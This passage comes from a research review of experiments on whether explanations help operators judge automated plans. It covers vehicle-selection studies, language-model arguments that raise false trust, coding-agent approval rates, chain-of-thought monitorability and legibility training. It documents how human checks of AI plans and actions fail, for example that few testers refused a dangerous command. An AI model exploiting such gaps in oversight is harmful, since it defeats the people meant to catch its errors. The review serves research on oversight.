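Two of the six pooled experiments were new, and tested whether people would use the reasoning better if they had asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied 73 students in the first and 88 in the second. The advice was right 80% of the time. In some missions participants received a simple or a full display, and in others they could choose between the two.

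Participants chose the full display for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it was free and appeared at once. About a fifth never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose did not improve their decisions. Like the search-and-rescue commanders who failed to ask for explanations, some participants may not have known when they needed an explanation.

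The full display also helped less in these experiments than in earlier ones. It did not significantly improve people's sensitivity overall in either experiment, though in the second they had an advantage with it by the last block of missions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues suggest that participants may need steady practice with a full display before they learn to use it efficiently. In the first experiment, the random alternation between the two displays could have reduced the benefit, as could the time people had to study each mission before the advice appeared.

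More information about reasons might also be useful without a recommendation, because someone who has to choose alone has more reason to study it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who did half of their missions with a recommendation and half without. Some saw no extra information, some saw the software's final scores, and others saw its calculations too.

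Participants correctly judged whether the information was accurate 94% of the time without a recommendation, compared with 93% with one. But the extra information helped them choose the right vehicle only when they also had a recommendation. In that case, people who had the information chose correctly 91% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have made them right 82.5% of the time. The difference between the two conditions was not itself statistically significant, so the results don't establish that reasons work only alongside a recommendation. They do count against the idea that people would make better choices if software gave them the reasoning and withheld the advice.

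Claims that transparency saves time also need care, because the result can depend on which displays are compared. In this experiment, participants took an average of 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 with the final scores, and 15.7 with the calculations as well. Adding the scores slowed participants down. Adding the calculations made the scores quicker to check, but participants who had neither were still the quickest.

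Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also say that in earlier experiments, people used advice less well when they were under time pressure or had a second task, and displays with more information did not make up for this.

### How much reasoning to show

A planner can report its confidence in a plan as well as its reasons for choosing it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told half of their participants whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60% of the time). These participants rejected more of the bad plans when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but they also rejected more of the good ones. Overall, they did no better than participants who never saw its confidence.

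McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that similar information made pilots less likely to follow bad advice about ice on their aircraft. The results may differ because low confidence was a stronger sign of error in the pilots' system. That system was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot who always did the opposite of its advice in those cases would be right 75% of the time. A student who did the same with the Recommender would be right only 40% of the time.

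The best-known evidence that an explanation can contain too much information comes from experiments with RoboLeader, a program that helps people manage groups of robots. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while doing other tasks. RoboLeader occasionally recommended a different route, sometimes wrongly. One group read only the recommendation. A second group also read the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group read the reason and when it was reported, such as one hour earlier.

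In the first experiment, participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative. Those who read the reason alone accepted fewer bad recommendations and chose better routes than those who read no reason. Those who also read the age of the report did about as badly as those who read no reason. Wright and colleagues think the age created ambiguity. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and participants had no way to find out. A third fact that they could have interpreted, such as "the fog will clear by noon", might have helped, so the result does not show that people can cope with two facts but not three.

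In the second experiment, the map showed what lay on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect overall. Participants may have needed them less because they could compare the routes themselves. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency about automation more than they helped anyone else. People less prone to it coped better with the extra information.

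The first RoboLeader experiment is an important exception to the pattern in the vehicle-selection studies, because giving participants a reason helped them reject bad plans. This may be because the reason included information about the world that they could not otherwise see. In the vehicle-selection task, all the hazards were already on the map, and the fuller display mainly saved people some arithmetic.

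### What the reviews and professionals add

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments published by the start of 2021 and grouped them by what participants had to do. When people responded to proposals, more transparency generally improved their decisions without increasing their workload, although its effect on speed varied. When people supervised a system and could take over from it, the results were moderately positive. When they only watched, the results were unclear, partly because researchers had seldom measured performance.

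Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the experiments into a single estimate because their statistics were reported too differently. Sargent and colleagues published a meta-analysis of transparency studies in 2023, which Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. But an average across studies can hide whether operators accepted more good plans or caught more bad ones.

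Only four of the 17 experiments used people with relevant experience, and two of those used car drivers. Skraaning and Jamieson's work with licensed nuclear operators is more informative. In their first two experiments, displays showed what the automatic controls of individual pieces of equipment were doing, and operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported a lower workload. In the third, software ran the start-up of an entire plant, and separate screens showed what it was doing. The operators noticed fewer problems and checked the plant less. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant, and that operators may not have been able to monitor both. In another of the experiments, airline pilots who saw more of a planner's reasoning made fewer checks of the airports it proposed for diverted flights. They may have understood the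 proposals better and so needed fewer checks, or they may have become careless.

Van de Merwe went on to study ship navigation. For his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when avoiding a collision, and developed displays in workshops with five. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations, along with the decisions of a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. Four versions of the display gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

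The navigators had better situation awareness with more information, and their workload was no higher. Heavy traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but greater transparency cancelled out this effect. The navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about using such displays when time is short.

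This is good evidence that professionals can understand an automated system better when they see its reasons. It is less useful for testing whether seeing reasons improves their performance, because the navigators had to interpret what the system was doing, not catch bad manoeuvres. A navigator can fully understand a proposed turn to starboard and still wrongly approve it. Professionals may also use a reason to decide whether the plan suits them, as some of the air traffic controllers in MAHALO seem to have done.

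### How far the results apply to real operations

Most participants in the vehicle-selection experiments were students of about 20. They typically watched a presentation, did 20 practice missions by hand, and then learned about the Recommender from a second presentation. Real operators train for much longer, which could make transparency either more or less valuable. The students' results improved with practice, and the full display sometimes helped them only towards the end. But an experienced operator might gain less from the display, because they might notice that a route is far too short for the terrain without seeing any calculation.

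The planners in these experiments also failed far too often for safety-critical work. Mercado and colleagues' software was wrong on three missions in eight. Researchers need frequent errors because an experiment lasts a few hours, and most participants would see no errors from a planner that failed once in a thousand missions. An operator using such a planner would read hundreds of sound explanations for every faulty one. If people already check less when the advice is right 90% of the time, as Gegoff and colleagues suspect, they would probably check even less with a planner that reliable. The students in the vehicle-selection experiments also learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, whereas a dispatcher who rejects a route seldom finds out how it would have gone.

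Rejecting a plan was also unusually easy in the experiments. Whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right, and participants could choose it with a click. A real operator who rejects a plan may have to make another one, perhaps with a supervisor asking about the delay. That extra work and pressure, which the experiments did not include, give operators a reason to accept doubtful plans.

The most important difference is that the display in the vehicle-selection task always showed truthfully what the Recommender had calculated, and the map always showed the real hazards. Any mistake therefore appeared as a mismatch on the screen, such as a 4 beside one storm symbol and a 14 beside the other. Looking for mismatches would not reveal a hazard missing from both the planner's model and the map, such as the unstable ceiling in the rescue robot case, or a stated reason that played no part in the choice.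 Even with truthful reasons and correct figures, participants who received the more reliable advice accepted about a third of the bad plans.

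## When do explanations lead people to follow a wrong plan?

In the vehicle-selection experiments, people who saw the software's calculations accepted about as many bad plans as people who did not. In some other experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow bad advice.

An explanation can make a wrong plan easier to approve without making it easier to judge. Suppose the rescue robot's planner proposes the north corridor, which has flooded, and adds a paragraph explaining why north is best. One operator may take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence and approve the route without reading them closely. Another may try to check the reasons, find that this takes longer than working out a route alone, and give up. A third may read every word and miss the false claims because the paragraph is fluent.

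Early evidence came from simpler kinds of advice. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer logic questions with help from software. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the software, whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published an experiment the same year in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Showing people how much weight the model gave each feature of an apartment did not improve their performance.

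### Whether people can check the reasons

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. Their main example is a maze. Finding a way through can take a long search, but if the software draws its path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. By contrast, if the software calls a film review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced that verdict, people still have to read the review to know whether the verdict is right.

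Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In all five tasks where the explanations allowed verification, people working with the software did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public when they did so.

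As with the maze path, an operator can follow a plan's steps and see whether each is possible. This shows that the plan works, but a better one may exist. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They predict that drawing only the path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Likewise, seeing both of the rescue robot's routes should help an operator more than seeing only the recommended one.

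*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations with mazes and is one of Fok and Weld's five successes. In its first experiment, 340 people had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. The software suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Half of the participants also saw the software's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), people who saw the path followed fewer wrong suggestions.

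Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort of checking. People can solve a small maze themselves, so a highlighted path saves them little effort. In a large maze it saves much more, so checking the software's suggestion becomes more attractive than trusting it. The form of the explanation also mattered. When the software described the same path in words ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it, people followed wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In another experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

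The two accounts are compatible, because Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees. But the account based on effort also predicts that the same explanation can be useless for an easy task and valuable for a hard one. This is encouraging for planning, because a schedule for forty vehicles is very hard to make, but checking whether one lorry can reach its next stop on time is easy. An explanation that lists hundreds of constraints, as MAPGEN's did, loses this advantage.

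The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations in another way. Whenever the software was wrong, its path went through a wall, so there was always a mistake in the path to find. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. Real planners can't offer this kind of help, because software that could detect where its path broke the rules would be built to reject that path.

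### Arguments written by language models

Language models produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people can tell the difference. They took problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about science but would struggle to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight of a model's answers, four of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the question.

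| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before they answer. Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and the same share of wrong ones, much like the students who saw the full display in the vehicle-selection task. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four judgements out of about a hundred in each group. That increase could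 be due to chance, and so could the benefit of seeing both sides, which was about seven judgements.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47%, and ranged from 41% to 44% in the other groups. So the experiment does not show that explanations left people worse off overall. Participants did badly at the task with or without an explanation, since guessing would have made 50% of their judgements correct.

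More worryingly, participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer was given. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted more answers than when they found it unhelpful (87% compared with 36%) but judged fewer correctly (56% compared with 67%).

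Conversation may make explanations even more persuasive. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to audit 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the software's verdicts, another could explore the reasons on a dashboard, and a third could ask a language model about the reasons. All three groups gave their judgement first and could then change it.

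| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but not necessarily because people judged the alerts better. The software was right on 14 of the 20 alerts, so someone who agreed with every verdict would have scored 70%. The group that used conversation scored barely higher, and its members nearly always gave up a correct judgement when the software contradicted it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that smooth answers discouraged people from inspecting the evidence. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so it is more certain that both kinds of explanation made people less willing to keep their own correct judgements than that conversation is worse than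 a dashboard.

### Plans that look right

These studies concern answers and alerts, but plans may be easier to check because they have steps. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a classical planner, which was always right, with a language model that was right half the time. Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms, two from each version of the planners. They correctly judged an average of 1.52 of the language model's two plans without explanations and 1.76 with them. Explanations did not significantly affect their trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct.

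This result is less encouraging than it looks because the explanations included whether the plan was correct. In one, participants read that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball. They read the explanation before accepting or rejecting the plan, whereas participants who saw the model's plans without explanations had to decide before learning whether the plans were correct. Surprisingly, people who had been given the answer still did not score 2 out of 2. An operator using a real planner has no such explanation, because nobody has yet worked out whether the plan is right.

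When participants could also ask the language model to revise part of its plan, they judged slightly fewer plans correctly (1.38 of 2) and reported slightly more trust, though neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed a revised plan must be a better one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 248 people used an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. It wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights, and then carried out the plan in a simulation. Half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, and half, chosen separately, could check and correct each action as the agent took it.

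Three of the six plans had flaws. The clearest case was a request to buy euros and then sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. A tutorial had taught participants this rule. Even so, 80% to 89% of those who could not edit the plan trusted it to produce the right result. He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were well organised and seemed to cover what the user had asked for.

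Some of the other misplaced trust in this study was more reasonable than it looks. He and colleagues rated the credit card plan as flawed, so they counted anyone who trusted it as mistaken. But when the agent followed that plan with nobody intervening, it got the right result 78% of the time, so users who expected it to work were usually right.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Few repaired the currency plan well enough, and the agent completed that task correctly for only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. Some people also damaged good plans. In the alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89% to 95% with the original plan and 75% to 82% when users could edit it. One participant said they left most plans alone because "they looked fine".

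A sound plan did not guarantee a sound result either. Of 717 cases in which the final plan had the highest rating, 235 still went wrong. When planning a trip to Japan, for example, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time by itself, and 22% to 23% when users could correct its actions. By checking the actions, users caught a fault they would have missed even with a perfect understanding of the plan.

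### How often people read what they approve

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, now ask people to approve plans as part of their daily work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

The first figure suggests that many people look at plans before approving them, but it does not show how many read them properly, because a user can reject a plan after glancing at the first line or approve it after studying it for ten minutes. Anthropic also does not say how many of the rejected plans were bad, so we cannot tell from the figure whether users reject the right ones.

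When users approve a plan, they may also be choosing how closely to supervise the work that follows. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that one approval option lets the agent edit files under an automatic check, while another makes it show the user each edit. It advises users to review a plan "like a contract" and not to approve one just because it is long or sounds confident.

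Anthropic also tested how well people check single actions. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

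Anthropic published these results while making the automatic check its default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. That would not easily explain why they became less careful as they received more requests.

Permission requests often contain too little information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines how agents handle users' files, found that requests showing a command but not what it would do to the files played a part in 31 of 290 reports. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of requests, played a part in 80 reports, including some of those 31.

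In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because they use agents more, but knowing about the problems evidently did not make them check every request.

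### Does better advice make people careless?

People may also check less because the advice is good. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could score their choices because the applicants had taken a mathematics test. Some recruiters received no advice. Others received recommendations that were right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or always, and they knew which kind they had.

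Recruiters whose advice was 85% accurate spent less time on each application than those whose advice was 75% accurate, and their judgements were less accurate. The difference in accuracy was significant on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but not when Dell'Acqua counted only right and wrong decisions. Recruiters with perfect advice did best. The harm from better advice therefore appeared only where the advice was good enough that people put in less effort, but still wrong often enough for this to reduce their accuracy.

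Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, C, and always leads to the right decision. In a simple version, a person checks only if the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than C. Suppose C is 0.2. If the advice is right 75% of the time, the chance of error is 0.25, so the person checks and is always right. If the advice is right 85% of the time, the chance of error is 0.15, so the person accepts all of it and is wrong 15% of the time.

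The experiment involved neither plans nor explanations. The model's assumption about checking also fits plans poorly, because an operator can study a schedule for forty vehicles for hours and still miss the fault. But checking a schedule takes much more effort than reading a job application, so operators are probably more tempted to skip it. The students in the vehicle-selection task also seemed to check less when the advice was better.

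Operators would carry out fewer bad plans with better software, even if they checked it less, judging by the results of the students who saw the calculations in that task. Software that was right 65% of the time would produce 35 bad plans in every 100, and operators would accept about eight. Software that was right 90% of the time would produce ten, and they would accept three or four. So less checking doesn't mean that operators should have worse planners, though Dell'Acqua suggests that some organisations may want lower-quality AI.

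Fok and Weld question whether relying on very good software without checking it is a mistake. If the software is right 99.999% of the time and the person only 60%, they consider it appropriate for an unsure person to follow the software's advice, even when it turns out to be wrong. That is a sensible way to judge the person's decision, but it also means that the person's approval adds almost no protection against the rare bad plan.

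### What makes an explanation useful or misleading

A useful explanation gives the operator something to check without relying on the planner. People could check the maze path because they could see the walls. Palod and colleagues cite a study of language models by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A recent photograph of the north corridor could give the robot's operator a similar check.

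An operator can check the reason given for a plan and still miss a fault that lies elsewhere. Fok and Weld give the example of lung cancer software that highlights a mark outside the lung, which should make any doctor suspicious. They think such obvious faults are uncommon, because bad advice often comes with a believable reason. Even a bad reason does not prove that the advice is wrong, so the doctor still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

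Arguments against a plan may help the operator see where to look for problems. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the group that saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the evidence is weak. If the same model writes both sides, a hazard it missed will probably be absent from both.

In an earlier study described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, making people think before they saw an explanation made them less likely to accept wrong advice but also less likely to accept right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a designer who keeps whichever explanation users prefer could easily choose a misleading one.

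Fok and Weld argue that an explanation doesn't have to describe how the software really reached its decision, as long as it lets a person verify the result. This is true of a single plan, such as a robot's route for the day. But an operator who is told only that the northern route is the safest and most efficient choice after careful analysis of all the factors has nothing to check.

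## How much performance does an understandable plan give up?

Explaining a plan doesn't change it, but a planner can also choose a different plan that the operator will find easier to understand, even if it is slower or uses more fuel. In published experiments, the extra time, fuel or other resources needed range from zero to nearly 200% of what the best plan uses. A planner that can easily explain its plan avoids much of this increase.

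### Plan cost, surprise and explanation

A plan is explicable if it is close to the one the operator expected. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had robots minimise the cost of a plan plus a penalty for its distance from the expected one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, also let the robot explain itself, at a cost that grows with the length of the explanation. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) combines all three costs. If the plan's own cost has a weight of 1, the planner looks for the plan π and explanation E with the lowest total of

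C(π) + α × surprise + β × length of E.

A simple measure of surprise is the difference between the plan's cost and the cost of the best plan, both calculated in the operator's model after the operator has heard the explanation. The length of an explanation is the number of facts it corrects. The designer chooses α and β, which set how much extra plan cost is worth accepting to avoid one unit of surprise or one correction.

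On the rescue operator's old map, the north route scores 14 and the east route scores 10, where lower is better. The robot can go east, go north without saying anything, or go north and tell the operator that the corridor is clear.

| Choice | True cost of route | Surprise | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| North, unexplained | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 + 4α |
| North, explained | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 + β |

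Going north unexplained beats going east if α is below 1. Going north with an explanation beats going east if β is below 4, and beats going north unexplained if β is below 4α. The robot therefore gives up its better route only when the penalties for surprise and explanation are both high, with α above 1 and β above 4. If α is 2 and β is 1, the totals are 10 for going east, 14 for going north unexplained and 7 for going north with an explanation. The robot goes north and explains the route, which adds 1 to its total, rather than going east, which would add 4.

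Choosing α is easier if it stands for something concrete, such as the chance that the operator overrules the unexplained route and sends the robot east. Overruling adds four units, so the expected cost of proposing north is 6 + 4α. A probability can't exceed 1, so on this reading proposing north is never worse than going east. An α above 1 would have to reflect some further harm, such as an argument that delays the rescue, or an operator who stops trusting the robot's later plans.

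The table also covers only one trip. If the robot goes east, the operator's map stays wrong, and the robot loses four units again on the next trip. The robot needs to correct the map only once, so over ten trips, explaining has a smaller total penalty than going east as long as β is below 40.

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Expectation-Aware Planning* for planners that must leave the operator unsurprised. If the penalties for all possible corrections add up to no more than the gap between the best plan and the next best, the planner will always keep its best plan. For the rescue robot, the gap is 4 and the map has three errors, so the result guarantees the north route if the penalty for each correction is 4/3 or less. This limit is stricter than necessary because only one of the three corrections is needed.

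In the paper's example, a robot crosses a damaged building, and each move carries a penalty of 10. If the penalty for each correction is 1, the robot takes its best route and corrects two facts on the commander's map. If the penalty for each correction is 100, it takes a route with a higher movement penalty, through a door, and corrects only one fact. The map shows the door as locked, but the commander learns otherwise by watching the robot open it.

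A correction also takes some of the listener's attention, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* recommends including this in β. A commander running a rescue, for example, may have little attention to spare for changes to a map.

### How much explicable plans cost in experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their method for producing explicable plans on a simulated rover that collected resources and made observations. They reported an efficiency loss of about 10%, although the plan lengths they list average 24.6 steps, only about 6.5% more than an ordinary planner's 23.1. This test used a set of rules in place of human judgement. In another test, 13 people watched videos of a robot building towers from blocks and rated how comprehensible its plans were. The explicable plans scored 9.65 out of 10, and the most efficient plans scored 6.92. Because the small efficiency loss and the high ratings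 come from different tasks, a robot might have to give up more than 10% to get ratings like these.

Some of the blocks were heavy, which the robot's planner took into account but the viewers could not see. In one case the optimal plan used extra moves with light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one, which looked wasteful. The explicable plan lifted the heavy block. Telling the viewers which block was heavy might have made the optimal plan just as easy to accept.

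An understandable plan sometimes gives up no performance. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) reports that explicable plans had the same cost as the lowest-cost plans in six of 13 driving problems, and a higher cost in the other seven. For example, a self-driving car can switch on its indicator before or after it changes lane. Both plans contain the same actions and have the same total cost, but other drivers will understand only the one that signals first. For a delivery robot, explicable plans had a higher cost in all eight problems.

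Kulkarni and colleagues gave 20 people a questionnaire to find out what drivers expected, and built the majority's answers into a model. They left out two questions on which people disagreed, including how a car should respond to a parked emergency vehicle. A planner that has to match people's expectations has no clear target when those expectations differ.

The largest differences come from Chakraborti and colleagues' search-and-rescue game, in which participants judged a robot's route on a map that might be out of date.

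| Route | Average cost | Average corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's best | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 + 2.5β |
| A compromise | 8.5 | 1 | 8.5 + β |
| The one people expected | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Based on these averages, the robot should take its best route if a correction costs less than 2, compromise if it costs between 2 and 7.5, and do what people expect only if it costs more than 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of cases, with 124 for the best routes but only 25 for the compromises.

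The compromise route required less explanation from the robot, but it still looked worse than another route on the participants' map. They asked for an explanation about as often as they did with the robot's best route.

Finding a good balance also takes computing time. Chakraborti and colleagues' planner took 16 to 93 minutes on three bartending problems in which the robot's model differed from the human's in ten ways. Sreedharan and colleagues' later method was often faster, but it solved only 39 of 75 test problems in the time allowed.

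Roboticists call a robot's movement legible if someone watching can tell its goal early, which is a narrower meaning than being easy to follow. Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two. The most direct path starts out much the same for either cup, so the robot can show its goal sooner by swinging its arm out to the right, although this makes the path longer. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far the arm could stray from the path people expected. Within the limit, exaggerating the movement made the goal clearer. Beyond it, the robot gave up more efficiency, and people became confused and less confident that they knew the goal.

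### Training language models to be checkable

Language models can face a similar trade-off when they learn to solve problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained one of OpenAI's models on school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

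The researchers then trained the model to write correct solutions that a much smaller model would accept. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the smaller model would learn to catch them. As training went on, people got better at checking the correct solutions, but the model solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for correctness. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model solved 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the one rewarded only for correctness.

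Kim and Lee largely avoided the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that was easier to check. Together the models got 56.9% of the problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model trained in much the same way as Kirchner and colleagues' model got only 22.3%, though this may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

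The rewritten solution may also not show how the solver reached its answer. That would matter to an operator who used a planner's stated reasons to predict its next plan.

Training for sound reasoning can improve performance. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model learned from its own solutions to fairly easy mathematics problems. When the researchers kept only solutions whose reasoning passed automatic checks, the model's score on a harder test rose from 45.5% to 51.2% over five rounds, compared with 46.2% when they checked only the answers. The checks tested whether the reasoning was sound, not whether a person could follow it.

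Reasoning sometimes has to be longer to be understandable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a model to reason more briefly, which saved computing but left out steps that a reader would need. On one set of science questions, its score for clarity and completeness fell slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale that goes up to 4. They then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its answers, which recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

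Anwar and colleagues adapted their scale from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which found that several leading models already scored highly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training only for correctness lowered a model's legibility score by just 2.1 points. Other language models assigned these scores, whereas Kirchner and colleagues timed people and counted their mistakes. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently, so the small losses in the later studies do not show that the legibility tax has shrunk.

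### What the Onboard Planner left out

Perseverance's Onboard Planner also gives up some performance for simplicity, but not to make its schedules easier to read. Like Copilot, it never backtracks to move an activity it has already placed.

Suppose the rover has to drive for an hour between 10:00 and 13:00, and take a photograph between 10:00 and 11:00 while standing still. The drive has the higher priority, so the planner places it first, at 10:00. The photograph no longer fits, and the planner drops it. A planner that backtracked could move the drive to 11:00 and fit in both.

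According to Reich and Chien, the developers ruled out backtracking to save computing time. The rover's computer has about one-fiftieth the power of a modern phone, and the planner has to share it with other critical software. Without backtracking, the developers could expect each round of scheduling to take less than 30 seconds.

While the planner builds a new schedule, it leaves the next stretch of the current one fixed. The developers had a way to predict how long each round of planning would take, which would have let the planner fix only as much of the schedule as necessary. They dropped this feature too, because they decided that the gains did not justify the extra complexity and testing, and gave the fixed stretch a constant length. The rover can still recover some of the lost time by starting activities early. The developers also replaced one of the heating calculations with a table,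 which helped them prove that the planner would always finish.

These choices also help operators. Operators who know the order in which the planner considers activities can work out that the drive displaced the photograph, and set the drive to start no earlier than 11:00. So a simple planner may be worth the lost performance even if nobody reads its schedules, because people still have to test it and write its instructions.

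### Is the trade-off a myth?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in predictive models where none exists. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or medical history, many different models tend to be about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple. Developers can also see what a simple model is doing, which helps them find mistakes in their data and improve the model.

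One of her examples is predicting whether people will be arrested again. Three short rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used and whose workings are secret.

In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Bertsimas and colleagues offer a way to measure how much accuracy an understandable model gives up in a particular case. They build a model in steps that a person can follow, such as adding one variable at a time, and compare its accuracy with that of a less restricted model. If a formula with three variables is right 84% of the time and one with thirty is right 86% of the time, the simpler formula gives up two percentage points of accuracy, and its users can decide whether that is too much.

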